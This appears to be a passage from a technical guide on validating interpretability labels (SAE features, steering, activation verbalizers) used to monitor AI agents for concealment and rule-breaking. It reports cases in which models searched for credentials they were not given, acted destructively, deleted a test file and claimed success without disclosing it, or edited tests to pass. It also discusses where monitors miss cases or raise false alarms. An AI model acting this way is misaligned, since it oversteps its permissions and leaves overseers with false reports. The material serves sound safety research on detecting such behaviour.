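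The advantage didn't appear in a second model, π0.5. In one part of that model, removing any single feature made little difference. In another, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, whichever ranking the team used. Jin and colleagues also can't detect events that leave the arm's path unchanged, such as an object slipping. Their written descriptions are of the events, and the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

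Agent transcripts make events easier to find, because the log already records tool calls, errors and refused permissions. A team could list every moment when an agent first edits a test file and rank features by how much their activation changes around those moments. It should do the same for ordinary edits as a comparison, because the activation of a feature for the agent's reasoning style would fall at the start of any tool call.

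### Linking activations to later actions

To label a planning feature, the team should first match each strong activation with the actions that follow. They should record at least the next three actions, since the agent may run a test before making the edit it planned. They should also record the feature's activity at the end of the last tool output, at the start and end of the reasoning, and on the control token before the turn. These measurements require transcripts written by the model under study, not replayed ones.

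The team next compares runs that branch from the same state. They cut a transcript before the decision and let the model continue it 20 times. Every continuation has the same activations up to the cut, so a feature's activity at that point can't show which continuations will cheat. But it may predict how many will, as in this invented example with four states.

| State | Feature activity at the cut | Continuations that edit the test |
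|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 of 20 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3 of 20 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 9 of 20 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 16 of 20 |

This feature might represent the planned edit, or how hard the honest repair looks. The team can check by comparing the 20 continuations of state 3, which all start from the same problem. If the feature is more active during the reasoning in the nine that edit the test than in the other 11, difficulty alone is a less likely explanation. The written reasoning will differ too, so the most useful cases are those in which the agent hasn't yet mentioned the edit. With 20 continuations of 500 tokens for each state, testing 100 states would take about a million generated tokens.

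Anthropic compared turns just before Mythos Preview did something destructive with turns from otherwise similar transcripts just before it stopped to think. Directions for positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions and directions for careful thinking were less active, and a search for features about destruction would have missed both.

The explainer's input then needs to include what happened before and after each activation. For the invented log, one of its passages might contain the following.

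| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| State summary | The tests are off limits, and one of 42 fails |
| Text around the active token | The agent compares rewriting the date code with changing the expected answer |
| Next three actions | An edit to the test file, another test run, and a message claiming a fix |
| Other continuations from the same point | 11 of 20 repaired the date code and nine edited the test |

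Showing the explainer the outcome makes it easier for it to label the story instead of the feature. The passages should therefore include cases where the feature was active but the agent didn't take the action, and cases where the agent took the action while the feature was inactive. The team can also swap the endings between passages. If the explainer then gives an equally confident label for a plan that matches the wrong ending, its labels probably come from the story.

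A short phrase is not enough to label a planning feature. Liu and colleagues describe what activates a feature, what it promotes, and how the two are connected, as with a feature that responds to cats and promotes affectionate words. They infer what a feature promotes from changes in the model's next-token predictions, which will often miss an action several steps away. For agents, the label could instead use the later actions and record the causal evidence separately: "Active when a test blocks the task. The agent changed the test within three actions in 14 of 20 passages. Effect on the agent's behaviour not yet tested."

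## Testing a label

Suppose an explainer reads 40 passages in which agents broke a rule and kept quiet about it, and labels the feature "hiding a broken rule". The label is still a guess based on those passages. It takes separate tests to check whether the feature is also active when nobody is hiding anything, whether it is inactive in most cases of hiding, and whether it affects what the agent does.

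### New transcripts and hard negatives

The team first checks whether the label predicts the feature's activity on transcripts the explainer didn't see. These transcripts should come from other tasks and, if possible, involve other tools. If the explainer's passages all came from email and shopping apps, the test could use coding tasks. The lie-detecting probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained did no better than chance on three of four unfamiliar kinds of lie, so success on familiar tasks is a poor guide to success on unfamiliar ones.

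The test also needs passages where the label predicts that the feature will be inactive. Random passages, such as recipes, are too easy because almost any label about concealment correctly excludes them. Hard negatives share the vocabulary, subject or even exact actions of the real cases. The results for the example feature might look like this.

| Transcripts | Active in |
|---|---|
| The agent breaks a rule and hides it | 82% |
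| The agent reads and summarises a report on a fraud | 4% |
| The agent writes a story about a clerk who hides a theft | 31% |
| The agent runs the same commands with permission | 6% |
| The agent breaks a rule and admits it | 11% |
| Ordinary work | 0.5% |

The label predicts activity only in the first row. The feature is rarely active when the agent reads about fraud, so it doesn't just respond to the topic. It is also rarely active when the agent has permission, so it doesn't just respond to the commands. The easiest way to make a negative example with permission is to use the early-instruction edit described above.

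The fiction row is a problem for the label because the feature seems to represent concealment by anyone the agent is writing about, including a character. The label should include this. Averaging over all the negatives would have hidden the problem, so the team should report each group separately.

Hard negatives also occur in real monitoring. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an activation verbalizer to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. Their method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

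### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

A feature can pass this test and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of honest transcripts, and one transcript in 1,000 is a real case. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are real cases, and the feature catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest transcripts. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%.

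This share is the *precision*. If p is the share of transcripts that are real cases, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The same feature has a very different precision depending on how common the behaviour is.

| Real cases | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% |

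Researchers often test labels on equal numbers of positive and negative passages, as in the first row. Anthropic's figure for clear cover-ups in Claude Code was lower than the one in the last row.

If one transcript in 1,000 is a real case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. If a feature raises no false alarms in n independent honest transcripts, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so the team would need about 3,300 honest transcripts with no false alarms. Even with no false alarms, METR's 1,014 reviewed benign runs could only show that the rate is below about 0.3%.

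A feature's false alarm rate also depends on the mix of transcripts. If 5% of a company's transcripts were fiction and the rest ordinary work, the example feature would raise false alarms on about 2% of all the transcripts, four times its rate on ordinary work alone.

A second check can raise precision. If a language model read the 1,089 flagged transcripts, kept 80% of the real cases and wrongly kept 5% of the others, 72 real cases and about 50 false alarms would remain, for a precision of 59%. But this assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, and both could easily wrongly flag a story about a thieving clerk.

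### Whether the feature misses cases

The *sensitivity* of a feature is the share of relevant texts on which it is active. Researchers can't measure this from activating examples, because they choose only texts on which the feature is active.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu measured feature sensitivity for a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating examples and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. They then counted how many of the ten activated the feature.

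The label was left out of the prompt because of early tests, in which new texts were less likely to activate the feature when the prompt also contained an automatically written description, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Without a label in the prompt, a bad label can't cause a low score.

Most features were active on most of the new texts, but some with high-scoring labels were not. Of 1,347 features with automatic label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. Chance may explain some of the 82, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would be active on five or fewer of ten texts about 15% of the time, but it is unlikely to explain the 23.

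To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing where each came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, the annotators rated 79% as indistinguishable from the activating examples and only one as unrelated. For real activating text, they rated 83% as indistinguishable.

One known cause is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stays inactive on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for maths might be inactive on algebra if the SAE also has an algebra feature. Similarly, a general deception feature could stay inactive when an agent falsely claims success if the SAE has a separate feature for such claims. This may be another reason most of the labelled deception features in the Secret Agenda game were inactive.

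Tian and colleagues also found lower average sensitivity in SAEs with larger dictionaries. Training a larger SAE may therefore not fully solve the problem of a missing concealment feature, because the larger SAE might have the feature but divide its cases among several others.

These results don't cover intent features. Tian and colleagues cut each feature's examples to about 21 tokens and kept only the features that stayed active on at least 90% of their shortened examples. This filter and a minimum number of examples removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. A feature that depends on an instruction 40,000 tokens earlier would almost certainly have been removed.

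For such a feature, the team can keep the real history and have a language model rewrite only the active sentence in ten ways. The team should then repeat the test with histories from other tasks. It should also have a model write new endings from the label alone, because comparing these with the rewrites helps to locate the problem.

| Endings written from examples | Endings written from the label | Likely explanation |
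|---|---|---|
| Mostly active | Mostly active | The label fits |
| Mostly active | Mostly inactive | The label is too broad or wrong |
| Mostly inactive | Mostly inactive | The feature misses many cases |

If the feature is insensitive, the label should carry a warning that inactivity is not evidence of honesty.

### What the feature makes the model write

The tests described so far check whether a label describes what activates the feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether labels also describe the feature's effect on the model's output. They amplified a feature while the model continued short openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. They gave a language model the label and the three resulting sets of texts, and asked it to pick the set that matched the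 label. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, labels written from activating examples led to the right choice 49% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these with labels from two *output-centric* methods:

- *Vocabulary projection* multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature promotes. This led to the right choice 57% of the time.
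- *Token change* amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. This led to the right choice 55% of the time.

In both methods, an explainer turns the list of tokens into a label. Labels made from activating examples together with these lists generally did best on tests of both inputs and outputs.

One feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which makes sense for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the feature's input or only on its output would be incomplete. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 features for which both labels had passed their tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features, complementary for 23 and unrelated for 13. For the other 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label.

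The output labels also helped to find text that activates features thought to be dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that were never active in Neuronpedia's data and wrote prompts based on the tokens each feature affected. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in another part of the model. Similar prompts might activate a concealment feature that never fires on web text, but the team would still need transcripts to learn when it activates in an agent.

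Both output-centric methods can describe only what single tokens express, and no single token may express a feature that makes an agent bypass a check. For agents, the team could keep the three-way choice but replace the short texts with full runs. For example, a judge would get the label "hiding a broken rule" and three sets of runs, one with the labeled feature amplified and two with random features amplified, and pick the set that fits the label.

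### When amplifying a feature prevents the act

Anthropic did a steering experiment on the session in which Mythos Preview searched for credentials it hadn't been given. Amplifying a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", which was active during the search, made the search much less likely, although one might expect the opposite.

Suppressing the feature also reduced credential searches, but the model worked on the task by ordinary means and didn't consider the risky action. When the feature was amplified, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Counting only credential searches would miss this difference, as in these invented results for 100 runs of each kind.

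| Steering | Searches for credentials | Refuses | Uses ordinary means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Feature suppressed | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Feature amplified | 15 | 75 | 10 |

In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature made the bad action more common, and strengthening it further led to refusal. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the action and the fact that it is bad, so a weaker dose prompts the action and a stronger one triggers a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the unsafe-code feature were all negative, led by "hateful" and "disgusted". But the similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical, so this supports the explanation only weakly, if at all.

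The reversed effect doesn't refute the label "unsafe and risky code", because the label describes what the feature represents, and a model that represents a danger more strongly may well avoid it. The effect would count against the label "makes the agent take risks".

If steering a feature changes nothing, that is weak evidence against its label, since the team may have used the wrong strength or layer. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's earlier steering results with Llama 3.1 and found that steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. They also found it hard to distinguish features with similar themes. So the team should try several strengths, steer random features for comparison, and record how often the model becomes incoherent.

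Steering results are most convincing when they match what happens without steering. As an earlier section described, directions for positive emotions were more active just before Mythos Preview's destructive actions. Anthropic found that adding those directions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Adding directions for frustration or careful thinking had the opposite effect.

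### Traits that a probe can predict but not control

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) studied five traits in an agent based on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out more or less of it and trained a probe on SAE features to tell them apart. He then turned each probe into a steering direction and ran the agent on 50 tasks under 36 conditions (1,800 runs).

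The probes for risk and tool use were trained on the same SAE and were about equally accurate, with R² (the share of variation a probe explains) of 0.795 and 0.792. But steering with them had very different effects. The strongest tool-use setting raised the average number of tool calls per task from 1.34 to 4.26, mostly through web searches. The risk direction reduced the agent's questions to the user but didn't replace them with other actions. In 70% of tasks, the agent called no tools.

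Yap concludes that a direction can predict a trait without controlling it. The conclusion is sound, but the evidence has weaknesses. The probes learned to distinguish two kinds of prompt, so their accuracy doesn't show that they could predict what the agent would do. Yap measured risk as the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, but such calls are often harmless. The effect on tool use is also less certain than it appears from the averages. Yap reports that the averages for tool calls other than questions to the user differed by 0.39 standard deviations. With 50 runs in each group, a standard t-test would give a p-value of about 0.05, which is far from significant after correction for the 35 steered conditions.

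The autonomy direction had the clearest effect. Steering with it at moderate strength cut the agent's questions to the user from 1.04 per task to 0.12 and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. But Yap found that all five directions mainly affected whether the agent acted alone or deferred to the user. A team that steered "persistence" and measured only persistence could easily have missed this. When testing the label "hiding a broken rule", a team should also measure how often the agent breaks rules openly and how often it acts at all.

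The effect of steering also depended on when it was applied. Steering the autonomy direction at every token had a large effect, steering only while the model read its input had a smaller one, and steering only while it wrote had no detectable effect. Yap takes this to mean that whether the model asks or acts is determined while it reads, and he links this to the model's unusual design. Other models may differ, but a team that steered this one only while it wrote would have wrongly concluded that the direction did nothing.

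### Agreement with another method

A different method of reading activations can provide a further check on a label. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An *activation oracle* receives the activations in its prompt, along with a question such as "Is this person being honest?". It is trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about a system prompt, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to guess nearby words.

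Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, each model gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle is often wrong, answers even when it has little evidence, and doesn't show how it reached its answer.

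An activation verbalizer, the method Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, has no set question and needs no known answers. Anthropic used to call its own method an activation oracle too and renamed it to avoid confusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published how the training works. They train the verbalizer together with a second model, the *reconstructor*. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a written description z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. Training makes this error as small as possible:

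‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Both models first learn from summaries of ordinary text, which gives the verbalizer a readable style. Training then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. The trained pairs explain 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Nothing in this process directly rewards true claims, and the verbalizer often makes false ones about the text. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview warns about invented details, but treats a concept as solidly supported if the descriptions mention it consistently, especially at several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this rule. Claims that recurred at nearby tokens were more likely to be true, and claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specifics. But they could only check claims about the text, and the same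 method can't show whether the model was "worried about being caught".

One case shows how a second method can correct a first impression of deception. Opus 4.6 did some arithmetic with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Earlier descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 for itself. SAE features supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The model still failed to report the conflict, but "planning to deceive" would have been a poor description of the cause.

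### A concept without a feature

The two methods can also disagree. Anthropic reports two training episodes in which the verbalizer's descriptions of Mythos Preview's activations mentioned a *grader*, meaning whatever would score the work, but the model never wrote about one.

In the first case, the model was instructed to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable that did nothing except state that no macro had been used. The verbalizer described this as a signal to possible checkers and a trick to hide what the code did.

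In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying one, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. At about 10% of tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions were about a grader, and they included worry about a penalty for deleting tests. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader.

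Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because the idea appeared in its descriptions at so many tokens, and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the feature. That is plausible, but the system prompt in the second episode stated that most of the model's reward came from passing the tests. The descriptions might partly reflect the model's memory of that sentence rather than an active plan to please a grader. Anthropic didn't test whether the grader awareness affected the model's behavior in either episode.

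Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on Opus 4.6, in a much simpler setting. The user wanted a random odd number, but the system prompt implied a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the verbalizer's descriptions to change the reward for even numbers to a penalty, turned the edit into a steering direction, and applied it at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random direction. This suggests that the description captured something that influenced the answer, at least on this one prompt.

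To test a label, the team can compare the verbalizer's descriptions of tokens where the feature is active with its descriptions of tokens from the same transcripts where the feature is inactive. Suppose the label is "hiding a broken rule", and the verbalizer mentions hiding something at 58 of 100 active tokens and 9 of 100 inactive ones. That difference supports the label. If the verbalizer mentioned hiding equally often at both, it would probably be describing the episode as a whole. A judge who doesn't know which tokens were active should decide whether each description mentions hiding.

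The verbalizer and the SAE feature read the same activations, so even good agreement between them is not fully independent evidence. If the model has just read an accusation of fraud, both may respond to the accusation. The verbalizer therefore needs to be tested on the hard negatives as much as the SAE feature does. Disagreement may mean that the label is bad, that the verbalizer invented its description, or that the SAE has no feature for the concept.

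### Retesting after further training

A label can also become outdated. Anthropic took transcripts of misaligned behaviour, cut them off just before the bad action, and let the model continue them before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user wanted became more common, while concealment and destructive actions became slightly less common.

Anthropic tried to trace these changes to particular features and largely failed. Steering the same feature often had different effects at different stages of post-training. A feature's effect on behaviour also had no clear connection to how much its activity had changed. A feature can therefore be active in the same situations as before but have a different effect, as in this invented example.

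| | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active when the agent hides a broken rule | 82% | 80% |
| Active when the agent has permission | 6% | 7% |
| Runs in which the agent hides a broken rule | 40 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| The same, with the feature suppressed | 18 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

The first two rows suggest that the label still describes when the feature is active. But suppressing the feature used to prevent more than half of the cases and now prevents almost none. A team that repeated only the prediction test would miss this change.

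After each round of training, the team should first check how well the SAE still reconstructs the activations, then repeat the tests with both old and new transcripts. The old transcripts allow a direct comparison because the text is identical, but they are only replays for the new version of the model, which did not write them. The team should also check any verbalizer it uses. Anthropic's, for example, was trained from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

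### Reporting the result

A label such as "hiding a broken rule" is easy to copy onto a dashboard, where readers won't know how well it did in tests. The team should therefore publish it with a short record of the evidence. The record for the example feature might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Active when the agent, or a character it is writing about, hides a broken rule |
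| Model and SAE | Model version, layer and size of the dictionary |
| Corpus | 40 passages from 24 tasks, all written by the model itself |
| Window | 256 tokens with role tags and a state summary |
| Prediction on new tasks | Active in 82% of real cases and 0.5% of ordinary transcripts |
| Hard negatives | Reading about fraud 4%, fiction 31%, same commands with permission 6%, open rule-breaking 11% |
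| Expected precision | About 14% if one transcript in 1,000 is a real case and the rest are ordinary work |
| Sensitivity | Active on 7 of 10 rewritten endings |
| Causal result | Suppressing the feature cut hidden rule-breaking from 40 to 18 of 100 runs; suppressing random features cut it to 38 |
| Second method | The verbalizer mentioned hiding at 58 of 100 active tokens and 9 of 100 inactive ones |
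| Not tested | Amplifying the feature; languages other than English |
| Valid for | This version of the model only |
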